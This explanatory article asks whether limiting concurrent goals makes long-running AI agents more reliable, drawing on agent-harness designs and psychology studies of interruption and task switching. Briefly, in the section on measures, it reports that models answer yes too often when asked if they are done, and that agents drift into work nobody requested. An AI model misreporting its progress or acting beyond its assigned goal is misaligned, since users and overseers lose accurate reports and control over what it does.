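# Does limiting concurrent goals make long-horizon AI agents more reliable?

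## Agents, goals and what a limit restricts

A goal limit caps the number of goals an AI agent may have started but not finished. The strictest limit is one, which requires the agent to finish each goal before starting the next. A limit is appealing for agents that work unattended for hours because it restricts how many goals they can leave half finished, but any goal beyond the limit has to wait. Software teams have long capped their work in progress in a similar way. Whether a limit helps AI agents is a newer question, and the phrase "one goal at a time" covers designs that work quite differently.

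### How a long-horizon agent works

A long-horizon agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a result over many steps, for minutes to days. On its own, the model only takes in and produces text. The software around it, the harness, supplies the instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules that let it act. In a typical step, the harness sends the model a body of text, the context, which holds the instructions, the actions so far and their results. The model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the work is finished or when a stopping rule, such as a spending cap, takes effect.

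A goal limit is usually part of the harness, not the model, so it is a serious candidate for improving reliability. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a context window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fills up, and that a model's performance declines well before that. Harnesses commonly handle this in two ways. In compaction, the harness replaces older parts of the context with a summary so that the work can continue. In a context reset, it ends the session and starts a new one from a structured handoff file. Both lose information. Over many rounds of compaction, the original goal becomes a summary of a summary, which Osmani considers the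 most common reason agents do things nobody asked for.

Files on disk survive compaction and resets, which is why many agents now have what *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a persistent workspace, with files, terminals and logs that outlast any one exchange. But the reason an agent stopped partway through a piece of code may exist only in the context, and compaction may remove it. A larger context window would not solve this problem either. Chen and colleagues distinguish between the length of a task, the amount of text a model can take in at once and the persistence of information in the system, and any of these can be large while the others are small.

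METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a person, and agents typically run several times faster on the tasks they complete. Everyday delegation succeeds less often than the week-long figure might suggest. OpenAI estimates that in October, without human intervention, its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

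### Goals, steps and standing constraints

Suppose a user gives an agent three jobs on an online shop: fix a bug that crashes the checkout, migrate the customer records to a new database, and write documentation for the shop's staff. The user allows the agent to build and test the migration on a copy of the records, but forbids it from touching the production database, the live one that customers depend on.

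Each of the three jobs is a goal. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state with a checkable criterion for completion, and the same definition works for goals. For instance, the repair is complete when the checkout passes its tests. A step is a single action toward a goal, such as reading the error log. A goal limit does not restrict steps, and one goal may take hundreds of them.

What counts as one goal depends on how finely someone divides the work. The user could describe all three jobs as one goal, "get the shop ready for launch", and a limit of one would then restrict nothing. If every page of the documentation counted as a goal, the same limit would apply dozens of times. Saying that a system handles one goal at a time therefore means little without specifying the size of the goal. METR's notion of a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into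 independent pieces is useful here. The launch doesn't meet that definition, since three people could do most of the three jobs separately.

The ban on touching the production database is a standing constraint, a requirement that applies throughout the work and is never completed. If it counted as a goal under a limit of one, it would permanently take the only slot and no other goal could start. If it waited in the queue, it would not apply while the agent repaired the checkout. A limit therefore has to apply to goals and not to constraints. This is harder in practice because users do not label their constraints. The user in the example might mention the production database only in the request about the migration. A harness that hides this request while the agent works on the checkout then hides the ban too.

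A queued goal is one the agent has received but not begun. A goal the agent has begun is active if it may receive the agent's next step, and suspended if the agent has set it aside unfinished. An agent that reads the checkout's error log, drafts the new database tables and returns to the log is interleaving two active goals. If it then sets the migration aside until the user approves the tables, the migration becomes suspended. A goal limit caps the total number of active and suspended goals, and queued goals don't count toward it.

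Much of the suspected harm comes from suspending tasks. People take time to resume an interrupted task (the resumption lag) and can confuse its details with those of another (interference). Similarly, an agent that returns to the migration has to work out from its context or files what it had decided and what was left to do.

### Three rules that pass for "one goal at a time"

Taken literally, the phrase means finishing one goal before starting the next. The agent repairs the checkout, confirms that the tests pass and only then begins the migration. Osmani describes two harnesses that come close. In one, from the AI company Anthropic, a coding agent runs in repeated sessions, each with instructions to make progress on one feature, run the tests, leave a progress note and save the code. The other, the Ralph loop, is a short script that picks the next unfinished task from a list, calls an agent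 to do it, runs checks, marks the task as done, failed or blocked, and starts over. A strict limit of one would make the agent wait when a task it had begun was blocked, but the Ralph loop moves on to another, which can leave two goals started and unfinished.

A second design gives each goal its own agent and runs the agents in parallel. In the example, one agent repairs the checkout while another migrates the records and a third writes the documentation. The system still has three goals under way, and someone or something has to keep track of them. Osmani reports that Cursor, which makes coding tools, settled on a version with planning agents that produce tasks, workers that carry them out without coordinating with one another, and judges that decide when a round is over. Running agents in parallel is already routine at OpenAI, where, according to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of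 researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Separate agents can still interfere with each other. The bug fix and the migration may both change the code that loads customer records, and neither agent has the other's reasons in its context.

A system can also leave several goals unfinished, show the model only the current one, and keep notes on the others in a file. Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-SWE*, built an add-on of this kind for a coding agent. An extra model call assigns each new request to a task. The add-on then passes on the parts of the conversation that belong to that task or to related ones, along with a short record of the task's goal, constraints, progress and pending work. If confidence in the assignment is below 0.8, the model receives the whole available history instead. This design restricts what the model reads but still lets the agent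 have any number of unfinished goals. It also depends on the quality of the record, because the model may not have access to an omitted decision when the agent returns to that goal.

For the online shop, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Goals under way in the whole system | Goals under way per agent | Unfinished goals in one context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, one agent | up to 3 | up to 3 | up to 3 |
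| Finish one before starting the next | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One agent per goal, in parallel | up to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Show only the current goal | up to 3 | up to 3 | 1 |

Real tools combine these rules, which makes their success hard to interpret. The Ralph loop begins every round with a fresh context, so it takes tasks in turn and also shows the model only the current one. If it works well, either feature could be the reason. Other agents finish each goal in turn but work in one long conversation. Such an agent still has the entire checkout repair in its context when it starts on the migration, so the repair could still interfere even though it no longer counts towards the limit.

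### What a limit might improve or worsen

*Completion* is the share of the agent's assigned goals that reach their end state, as confirmed by a check other than the agent's own word. Zhang and colleagues use the term task closure for much the same thing. The outside check is necessary because, as Osmani notes, when a model is asked whether it is done, the answer is yes more often than it should be.

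An agent *drifts* when its actions gradually depart from the goal it was given. For example, an agent that sets out to stop the checkout from crashing might end up redesigning the payment page. An agent can drift this way with only one goal, so a goal limit can at best remove the part of drift that other goals cause.

*Abandonment* covers every started goal that the agent never finishes, whether it drops the goal, forgets it or falsely reports it as done. This measure can make a limit look more effective than it is. If the run stops early, an agent with a limit of one can have at most one goal half done, because it has not begun the rest. A user who still has no documentation will not care much whether the agent abandoned it or never reached it, so neglected goals in the queue have to count as well. This is a reason to measure completion against everything the user asked for.

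*Delay* is the time until the user gets a result. Lead time counted from the request is a suitable measure because it includes time in the queue. A limit can shorten or lengthen the delay even if switching between goals has no overhead. Suppose each of the three jobs needs two hours of work. An agent that takes them in turn delivers after two, four and six hours, an average of four. An agent that rotates among them every hour delivers after four, five and six, an average of five. Now suppose the migration comes first and, after its first hour of work, has to wait four hours for the user's approval. An agent that may not start anything else delivers after six, eight and ten hours, an average of eight. If it may do the other two jobs during the wait, it delivers after three, five and six, an average of about 4.7.

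*Compute use* is the amount of processing the work requires, usually counted in tokens. Because the harness sends the context again at every step, a long history of other goals adds to the tokens processed in each later step, even when that history is irrelevant. Waiting delays the user and any queued goals, but it need not use any computation. Osmani describes platforms that pause an agent for hours until a person responds, then resume it with its state intact.

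### Load, concurrency and shared context

An agent with ten tasks may do worse than an agent with one for several reasons. It has more to do (its load is higher), it may have more goals under way at once (its concurrency is higher), and the text of all ten tasks may be in one context. A goal limit directly restricts only concurrency.

Load alone can produce a high failure rate. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each task, and the tasks are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of completing all of ten tasks (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A fixed allowance of time or tokens has a similar effect, because ten tasks must share what one task could use alone. The length of a single task is also a poor measure of load. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A model that can complete one week-long project may or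 may not be able to handle forty unrelated one-hour requests in the same session.

Chang and colleagues ran agents on each of 200 coding tasks twice, once on its own and once interleaved with work on four other unfinished tasks. Both runs used the same requests and tests for the scored task, and every task had its own copy of the project's files, so edits to one could not damage another. Even with these controls, the interleaved run had a higher load and a fuller conversation as well as more goals under way, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the harm. Interleaved sessions also used 4.5 to 11.1 times as many tokens, but Chang and colleagues caution that this ratio describes the combined work on all the tasks, not the tokens needed to resume one.

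A fair test holds the total work constant. Every version of the agent gets the same three jobs and the same overall allowance. The only difference is that one version finishes each job before starting the next, while the other alternates between jobs. Both work in a single conversation. Load is then equal, so a difference in completed jobs points to concurrency. Running both versions again with a separate context for each job would show how much of that difference depends on sharing. Experimenters would also have to rotate which job comes last, because the last job in a finish-first run starts with the longest history behind it. At least one job should have to wait for something outside the agent's control, such as the user's approval of the new tables, because a limit does the most harm in that situation.

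## Interrupted people and the memory for goals

Psychologists have studied suspended goals for about a century, mostly by interrupting people. In 1927 Bluma Zeigarnik reported that people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones, though later researchers had difficulty replicating this. In a typical modern experiment, a computer interrupts a participant's task with a different one and measures the resumption lag, the time between the end of the interruption and the participant's first action back on the original task. Some experiments also vary the interruption lag, the time between a warning of the interruption and its start, such as the seconds a phone rings before someone answers it.

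Much of this research tests one theory, the goal-activation model. The model is relevant to goal limits because it separates the factors that might make a suspended goal hard to resume: how long ago the person left it, what competes with it in memory, and what reminders are available when they return.

### A goal as an ordinary memory

Earlier theories often assumed that the mind keeps goals in a stack, with the newest on top. Completing that goal would remove it and expose the one beneath, intact. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that the stack began as a simplification for computer simulations and that psychologists gradually came to treat it as a fact about memory. In their model, a goal is a memory like any other. Its activation rises with use and decays with time, and the most active goal when a person consults memory directs what they do next.

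The formula for activation is

m = ln(n / √T)

where m is the goal's activation, n is the number of times the person has retrieved it, and T is the time since they formed it. Altmann and Trafton assume that a person who concentrates on a new goal can retrieve it once every 100 milliseconds, and they estimate that people do this for one to two seconds. A goal that gets 1.5 seconds of concentration therefore begins with 15 retrievals. The table shows what happens if the person then sets it aside and does not think of it again. T is in tenths of a second, the unit that reproduces the examples in the paper.

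| Moment | n | T | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration ends | 15 | 15 | 1.35 |
| 5 seconds later | 15 | 65 | 0.62 |
| 60 seconds later | 15 | 615 | −0.50 |

Altmann and Trafton set the threshold for retrieval at zero, so after a minute this goal is usually out of reach without a reminder. Its activation falls quickly at first and then more slowly, by 0.73 in the first 5 seconds and 1.12 in the next 55. The last figure is rough because, as Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) point out in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, the formula is a simplification that works for up to a few tens of seconds.

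### Interference, strengthening and priming

Old goals fade gradually, whether completed or set aside, and compete with the current goal until they fade. Altmann and Trafton define the *interference level* as the expected activation of the strongest competitor. Activations fluctuate at random, so even when the current goal is above this level, it is sometimes less active than an old one. The model therefore predicts that people will occasionally act on the wrong goal, and more often when the current goal is only slightly above the interference level.

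For a steady stream of goals that all receive the same amount of concentration, the interference level is

ln(n) − ln(t)/2 − s × ln(1/(2s) − 1)

where t is the interval between new goals and s is the amount of noise, which Altmann and Trafton set at 0.3. With 15 retrievals per goal and a new goal every 7 seconds, the level is about 0.71. A fresh goal at 1.35 is well above it. The goal in the table is already slightly below it after 5 seconds. If new goals arrived every 14 seconds instead, the level would drop by 0.35, which is a small quantitative argument for taking on goals more slowly.

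The *strengthening constraint* is that a new goal needs concentrated attention to rise above the interference level. This takes time, so people should pause when they set goals. Too much concentration is counterproductive, because a stronger goal interferes more with later ones. If every goal received 3 seconds instead of 1.5, the margin between a fresh goal and the interference level would shrink from 0.65 to 0.30. If every goal received only half a second, each would fall below the retrieval threshold several seconds before the next one arrived.

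Strengthening explains how people start a goal, but a suspended goal is usually weaker than the goals that came after it. According to the *priming constraint*, a person can recover it only with a cue that adds to its activation. The cue can be an object on the screen or a thought, but the person has to attend to it together with the goal before leaving, to form the association, and again on return. A good cue is hard to overlook and brings few other goals to mind. The constraint predicts that people will resume more slowly if they had no time to form the association or if the cue has changed.

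### The Tower of Hanoi test

Altmann and Trafton first tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks of different sizes on three pegs. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. Suppose four disks are on peg A and the largest has to go to peg C. The third disk from the top must first go to B, which requires the second to go to C, which requires the smallest to go to B. Before the first move, the player has formed four goals and can act on only one.

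The timings came from experiments John Anderson and colleagues published in 1993. In four-disk puzzles, the first move took 9.7 seconds on average, while routine moves took about 2. Two later moves that also required planning took 6.6 and 5.4 seconds. Each round of planning involved one fewer goal than the one before, so the pattern fits the strengthening constraint, with one to two seconds of concentration per goal.

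A computer simulation of the model accounted for 99% of the variation in timings on four-disk puzzles and 95% on five-disk puzzles, but a simulation with a perfect goal stack fitted the timings equally well. The errors are better evidence. Altmann and Trafton fixed all the settings of their simulation and then used it to predict how many moves people would need, including wrong ones. It needed an average of 17.7 moves for four disks and 50.6 for five, compared with 19.2 and 53.5 for people. Perfect play takes 15 and 31. The stack simulation never makes a wrong move, so it cannot explain the extra moves.

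Altmann and Trafton also disabled the retrieval of suspended goals, which forced the simulation to plan again from the largest misplaced disk. The simulation then accounted for only 52% of the variation on five-disk puzzles. The disks also act as cues in the simulation, since moving one often uncovers the next one to move. The simulation shows that such cues would be enough to solve the puzzle, but Altmann and Trafton had no direct evidence that the players used them.

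### Time away and the work in between

In the puzzle data, players suspended goals as part of their own plan, whereas later experiments interrupted them. In all the later experiments described here, the computer also returned participants to the original task, so the results show how well people resumed a task, not whether they would have remembered to return to it.

If goals decay, longer interruptions should cause longer resumption lags. But in 1989, Gillie and Broadbent found that interrupting a computer game with simple arithmetic did not harm performance, whether the arithmetic lasted 30 seconds or 2.75 minutes. Hodgetts and Jones timed individual moves in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (2006). In their puzzle, the player rearranges five disks of equal size and different colours to match a picture. Twenty students planned each solution in advance, and on some trials a mood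 questionnaire interrupted them after the third move. The fourth move took 2.7 seconds without an interruption, about 4.9 seconds after a 6-second interruption and about 6.1 seconds after an 18-second one.

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (2008), measured how the resumption lag changes with the length of the interruption. Students programmed a simulated video recorder and, during interruptions, followed a moving aeroplane with the mouse. In an experiment with interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds, the lag rose quickly and then levelled off, as the model predicts. The fitted curve gives a lag of about 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58. This could explain the earlier null result, because Gillie and Broadbent's shortest interruption was already on the flat part of the curve,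 and they measured overall performance instead of the first action after the return. However, the experiment had only 11 usable participants, and the curve is weak evidence about goals that people leave for an hour.

People also take longer to resume a task after a more demanding interruption. In a third experiment, Monk and colleagues interrupted 36 students with a blank screen, the aeroplane task or a demanding memory task in which they compared each spoken letter with the one before. The average lags were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds, respectively. Each extra second of interruption added about 39 milliseconds to the lag with the memory task but only 11 with the blank screen. Participants also resumed at the wrong step more often after the memory task (6%, against 2% or less in the other conditions). Monk and colleagues infer that people rehearse a suspended goal when they can, and that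 demanding work prevents this.

In one of Hodgetts and Jones's experiments, the target picture was hidden during the solution, so the 27 students had to rely on memory, and every interruption lasted 9 seconds. The next move took 2.0 seconds without an interruption, 2.8 after a blank screen, 5.2 after a series of up to four easy sums and 6.8 after one hard sum. If the number of intervening goals determined the interference, the easy sums should have caused a longer delay than the hard one. Hodgetts and Jones suggest that a hard task draws on a limited supply of activation that would otherwise help to maintain the suspended goal. This explanation goes beyond the published model, and it means that the number of goals is at best a crude measure of how much they interfere.

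Another experiment by the same researchers comes closest to testing whether it helps to finish one goal before starting another. Twenty-four students did easy or hard sums either in the middle of a puzzle or between two puzzles. Sums in the middle of a puzzle delayed the next move, and hard sums delayed it more, but sums between puzzles had no detectable effect on how long students took to plan the next one. Students were also slower at the sums when they had a half-finished puzzle to remember, so the suspended goal slowed both tasks. A delay of a second is harder to detect between puzzles, because planning a whole puzzle takes much longer than making one move. Even so, the result favours switching at the end of a goal over switching partway through.

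### Warnings and reminders

When people cannot finish a task before switching to another, the priming constraint suggests that they can prepare before they leave it. Trafton and colleagues tested this with 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who planned missions for a fleet of simulated tanks. Each person worked through three 20-minute sessions, each interrupted ten times by about 30 seconds of classifying objects on a radar-like display. Eight participants saw a warning 8 seconds before each interruption, and their controls were frozen for those 8 seconds. The other nine had no warning. All of them thought aloud.

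Participants who got a warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, and those who didn't prepared for 3.1, though no one had told either group to prepare. Most of the preparation (62%) was about what to do next. For example, one participant planned to adjust a tank's munitions "when I come back". In the rest, participants rehearsed where things stood. In the first session, the group with a warning resumed about four seconds faster. The warning took eight seconds, twice as long as it saved, but Trafton and colleagues believe that one or two seconds would work equally well.

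In *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (2006), Hodgetts and Jones tested such a short pause in their disk puzzle without telling participants what it was for. When the mood questionnaire covered the screen at once, the next move after it took 6.65 seconds. When the puzzle froze for 2 seconds first, the next move took 4.81 seconds. Uninterrupted moves took 3.50 seconds, so the pause removed nearly 60% of the delay. A small questionnaire in the corner, which left the puzzle visible, worked about as well as the pause.

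Hodgetts and Jones tested whether the disks served as cues by rearranging their colours during the interruption and changing the target picture to match, so that the same moves still solved the puzzle. This increased the time to make the next move from 5.72 to 6.62 seconds. Changing the colour of the pegs, which is irrelevant to the solution, made no difference. In a further experiment with 40 students, a 3-second pause helped only when the disks kept their colours. The priming constraint predicts this, because time to form an association doesn't help if the cue is gone. Some of the delay may instead come from people stopping to check that their plan still works with the new colours.

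Pausing for 2 seconds to prepare saved about 2 seconds, so participants did not finish any sooner overall. Preparation is more valuable when losing one's place leads to a mistake.

### Losing one's place

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, measured such mistakes. The study had 300 undergraduate participants, according to HealthDay's *Even Brief Interruptions Dramatically Increase Errors*. The students repeatedly worked through seven steps in the order spelled out by the word UNRAVEL. At U, for example, they judged whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at N whether a letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet. Any step could be done with any display, so nothing on the screen showed which step was due.

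Interruptions that averaged 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which people skipped or repeated steps immediately afterwards. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the task, doubled it. Other kinds of error did not increase. People could still make the judgement each step required but lost track of which came next, which suggests that the interruptions disrupted memory for their place in the task rather than attention in general.

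The time away cannot be the whole explanation. In *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*, Altmann and Trafton (2015) inserted 1-second blank screens at random points in the same task, and the 150 participants kept their place better. They explain that an empty second makes the latest step stand out more from earlier ones. The participants' reports also suggest that they kept their place during the longer interruptions mainly by rehearsal. The task deliberately removes every external reminder, so its error rates are probably much higher than those in ordinary work. In a study of people making coffee, the error rate reached only 4% even when the interruptions came at the worst moments.

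### Spatial memory and practice

A person who returns to a half-read page may remember where they were on it but not what they meant to do. Ratwani and Trafton (2008), in *Spatial memory guides task resumption*, tracked the eyes of 13 students who copied the odd numbers from a column of 11. After a 15-second interruption, the students looked within two cells of their previous position more than half the time, and they did not start again at the top.

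If memory for location guides resumption, a spatial interruption should disrupt resumption more than a non-spatial one of equal length. Ratwani and Trafton tested this with 36 other students, interrupting half with sums and half with a task comparing rotated characters. The average resumption lag was 3.98 seconds after the sums and 4.51 seconds after the rotation task, and the students' eyes landed further from the right place after the rotation task (3.5 cells, compared with 2.6 after the sums). The rotation problems do not seem to have been harder, since students completed more of them with similar accuracy.

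These results show that the goal-activation model was incomplete, because it did not include spatial memory, but they don't rule out decay or require a return to the goal stack. Ratwani and Trafton propose a combination in which memory for location leads the eyes to the right cue, and the cue then brings back the goal. On this view, an interface that rearranges itself while the user is away would make resumption harder even if it still displayed all the same information.

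Practice can also shorten the lag. In the tank experiment, participants without a warning improved so much that by the second session there was no reliable difference between the groups. With 17 people, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but the improvement was clear. Everyone still lost slightly over a second per interruption in the last session, which may be the basic switch cost of changing tasks. In the disk puzzle, participants resumed faster with experience in some experiments but not in others, though they had far fewer interruptions to learn from, usually six or eight compared with thirty. More frequent interruptions do not always make each return harder. Monk found in 2004 that people resumed *faster* when interruptions were more frequent, perhaps because they learned to keep rehearsing.

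### Implications for a goal limit

In the goal-activation model, finishing each goal before starting the next helps mainly because it leaves no suspended goal to recover. It also reduces interference, because people have to keep returning to half-finished goals, which strengthens them as competitors in memory. Some interference remains even with a limit of one goal, because completed goals linger in memory too. People may also still have to suspend parts of that one goal. A developer who works only on the online shop's database migration may have to set aside one table while repairing another, just as a Tower of Hanoi player suspends three goals before the first move.

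Good cues and time to prepare can have part of the same effect as a limit while still allowing a second goal. If the developer has to wait for approval of the new tables, they could write down the next step of the migration and leave the note beside the relevant table before turning to the documentation. A strict limit would avoid the difficulty of resuming the migration but leave the developer idle during the wait. If language models are vulnerable to similar interference, an agent faces the same choice. Under the memory-for-goals model, the case for a limit is strongest when suspended work leaves no distinctive reminder or when switches come too abruptly to prepare one.

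## The cost of alternating between tasks

Interruption experiments measure how well people resume a half-finished task, whereas each trial in a task-switching experiment is a complete task that takes about a second, such as judging whether a number is odd or even. Psychologists measure how much slower and less accurate people are when the next trial requires a different task. Switching slows participants down even though they finish each task before starting the next, so a goal limit can reduce the number of switches but cannot remove the slowdown from each one.

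### Switch cost, residual cost and mixing cost

*Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (Rogers and Monsell, 1995) separated the cost of switching tasks from the cost of keeping two sets of rules in mind. Comparing people who alternate between two tasks (ABAB) with people who repeat one (AAAA) combines these costs, because the alternating group has to do both. The paper instead used a design called alternating runs, in which the task changed on every second trial (AABB) in five experiments and on every fourth in a sixth. Participants saw a pair of characters and classified either the digit as even or odd or the letter as a consonant or vowel. They had both tasks in mind throughout, so the difference in performance between the first trial of a run and the later ones is the cost of switching.

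The order was predictable, so participants could prepare. The switch cost fell as the pause before the next pair of characters increased to 0.6 seconds. But a large part of it, the *residual cost*, remained even with 1.2 seconds to prepare.

The *mixing cost* is the extra time people take on a task because they must keep a second one ready. Psychologists measure it by comparing repeat trials in a mixed block with trials in a block that contains only one task. Suppose someone classifies letters in 500 milliseconds when there are only letters, but when digits are mixed in, they take 580 milliseconds on repeat trials and 800 on switch trials. The mixing cost is 80 milliseconds and the switch cost is 220. If a long pause brings switch trials down to 700 milliseconds and leaves repeat trials at 580, the residual cost is 120.

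Measured switch costs are usually tenths of a second, and people also tend to make more errors after a switch, as Monsell (2003) notes in the review *Task switching*. Part of the measured cost may have little to do with changing tasks, because the same letter or response key sometimes comes up twice in a row on repeat trials, which makes the response faster. In *Feature Integration and Task Switching*, Schmidt and Liefooghe (2016) used the same kinds of letter and digit judgements and found that the switch cost shrank once they controlled for these repetitions.

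### Reconfiguration and carry-over

One explanation for the switch cost is that people have to reconfigure their minds for the new task. They must attend to the other character, recall the other rule and link the answers to the keys. Preparation reduces the cost, which supports this explanation, since people can do some of this work in advance. Rogers and Monsell attribute the cost that remains after preparation to a part of the reconfiguration that only the new stimulus can trigger. They found this remaining cost only on the first trial of the new task. If it came from the slowly fading influence of the old task, the second trial should have been somewhat slow too.

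The other explanation is carry-over. The old task may still be active, or the new one may still be suppressed from the last time the person set it aside. In the same experiments, participants were slower, and lost more time on switches, when the display included a character from the other task, which suggests that a stimulus can activate a task people have recently associated with it. Experiments with three tasks provide evidence of suppression. People respond more slowly to the last task in the sequence ABA than in CBA, so a task they left recently is harder to return to than one they left earlier. If a task's activation simply decayed, the more recent task would be easier to return to, so the result suggests that setting a task aside itself makes it harder to resume.

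In other experiments, participants had to withhold their response on some trials when given a signal. The switch cost appeared after trials with a response but not after trials without one, which implies that performing a task causes more carry-over than preparing for it. Monsell concludes that both explanations are partly right. More recent versions of the reconfiguration account allow for a gradual process instead of a separate stage, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart.

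Preparation can make reconfiguration easier but may do little about carry-over. For a language model, the closest equivalent of carry-over is text from the previous task that remains in the context, which a note about the next task would not remove.

### Programmers returning to their code

Someone returning to a software project has to recall much more than a simple rule. *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber, 2009) analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers. A new session began whenever a programmer became active again after a break of at least 15 minutes, and the *edit lag* was the time from then until the first change to the code. Among sessions with any edits, the lag was under a minute in only 10% and over half an hour in about 30%.

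More detailed recordings from 12 of the programmers show some of what they did before their first edit. They changed the code without first visiting another part of it in only 7.5% of 1,213 sessions, and they usually looked at between 2 and 12 places before editing. When their first edit was in the same block of code they had last edited, they made it within a minute 35% of the time, so the old location seems to have been a good cue. But it was seldom enough, because their first edit was in that block in only 17% of sessions.

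Parnin and Rugaber describe these lags as an upper bound on the time lost to interruptions, because the recordings do not show whether a programmer was resuming an old task or starting a new one. Reading code or looking for a bug is also often the work itself, and a programmer who never took a break might read for half an hour before the next edit.

*Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) reports a survey of 371 programmers, who relied heavily on notes in several media. Programmers seem less willing to maintain a formal record. Parnin and Rugaber examined usage data for a popular programming tool from November 2008 and found that 11,206 people viewed a task list, but only 22 created a subtask. A harness can require an agent to keep the kind of detailed record that programmers rarely bother with.

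### Fragmented office work

For *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) followed 24 managers, analysts and software developers at a company that provided technology and accounting services. Over more than 700 hours, observers timed each activity to the second and grouped activities by purpose into "working spheres", such as fixing a client's application. A working sphere is therefore close to a goal. People worked in about 12 spheres each and spent an average of 11 minutes in one before they switched or were interrupted.

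Interruptions ended 57% of these stretches of work, and about half of the interruptions were self-imposed. People resumed 77% of the interrupted work on the same day. On average, they returned to it after 25 minutes and 26 seconds and worked in 2.26 other spheres in between. The times varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 55 minutes, so a typical return was probably much quicker than the average.

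Workers found interruptions about their current work helpful and interruptions about something else disruptive. One person described forgetting what they had already tested and testing it again. Most said they preferred to finish one task before starting another, but they kept switching as priorities changed. The study shows how fragmented the work was, but the researchers did not measure whether people who switched more got less done.

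In a 2006 interview with Gallup, Gloria Mark reported a similar average from this research. When the 36 people studied resumed interrupted work on the same day, they did so after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. That time includes everything they did before they went back, which was usually about two other tasks. If a worker helps a colleague for 20 minutes and then needs 10 seconds to find their place, this measure counts 20 minutes and 10 seconds, although the resumption lag is only 10 seconds. The average has nevertheless become a popular claim about lost productivity, and UC Irvine's summary of a *Forbes* article describes it as the time people need "to fully regain focus". When Gallup asked how much productivity is lost, Mark said that there must be some loss but that its size was unknown.

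Other figures need similar care. Parnin and Rugaber cite a 1995 study by O'Conaill and Frohlich as showing that people never resumed 40% of interrupted tasks. Mark and colleagues cite the same study as showing that people did not resume 41% right away, in which case they could still have finished all of them later that day. Parnin and Rugaber also mention a diary study in which resumed tasks took twice as long as others. But longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted, so some of that difference would appear even if interruptions did no harm.

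### Whether people come back to unfinished goals

Abandonment depends on whether people return to an interrupted task at all. In the office study, people made 90% of same-day returns without any visible prompt from another person. Zeigarnik's claim about memory might explain this, and so might Maria Ovsiankina's finding, published a year later, that people tend to resume interrupted tasks without being told to.

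Only Ovsiankina's finding, that people tend to resume interrupted tasks, has held up well. *Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) combined results from 59 publications. In a typical experiment, participants worked on a series of short tasks, half of which the experimenter interrupted, and later listed the tasks they remembered or had a chance to resume them. Across 38 publications, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every completed one, so interruption gave no memory advantage. Across 21 publications, they resumed interrupted tasks about 67% of the time.

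Zeigarnik's own result was much larger, partly because she calculated a ratio for each participant and then averaged the ratios. Suppose one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four completed ones, and another recalls four and eight. Their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, although together they recalled twelve of each. The sounder method of comparing group totals lowers Zeigarnik's ratio from 1.90 to 1.61, which is still far above the later average. Ghibellini and Meier suggest that her participants were unusually involved because professors had such authority at the time. Their own data offer little support for this, since people recalled fewer interrupted tasks than completed ones in experiments that put pressure on them to perform (a ratio of 0.88) and slightly more in relaxed ones (1.07).

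The 67% figure is only a rough indication. Rates in individual publications ranged from 36% to 100%, and the methods varied. Some experimenters left people alone in a room with the unfinished task, so they may have continued out of boredom. Ghibellini and Meier compare the rate with a chance level of 50%, but nobody knows how often people would have picked up the same task if they hadn't already started it. The tasks were also puzzles and drawings rather than projects left for a week.

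Still, the experiments suggest when people are less likely to return to an interrupted task. In one, participants who knew in advance that they would be paid for taking part resumed less often, perhaps because they saw their job as taking part rather than finishing the puzzle. In others, people were less likely to resume when the alternative task resembled the interrupted one, as if completing a similar task were a substitute. Remembering the task does not seem essential to resuming it. Some patients with severe amnesia resumed a puzzle they could not recall, though they may simply have been passing the time.

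Unfinished goals can also interfere with other work. In *Consider it done!*, Masicampo and Baumeister (2011) found that unfinished goals caused intrusive thoughts while people read an unrelated text and made words related to the goals come to mind more easily. These effects disappeared when participants made specific plans for the goals, even though the goals were still unfinished. A person may therefore get some of the benefit of finishing a task by deciding exactly when and how to continue it. The plan must still prompt them to return at the right moment, particularly if the goal no longer comes to mind on its own.

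An AI agent may have no comparable tendency to resume suspended goals. If neither its context nor its harness contains a reminder of a suspended goal, it could end the run without returning to it. Finishing each goal before starting the next prevents this kind of abandonment, but a harness might also prevent it by storing a specific next step for every suspended goal and checking the list before letting the agent stop.

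### From tenths of a second to hours

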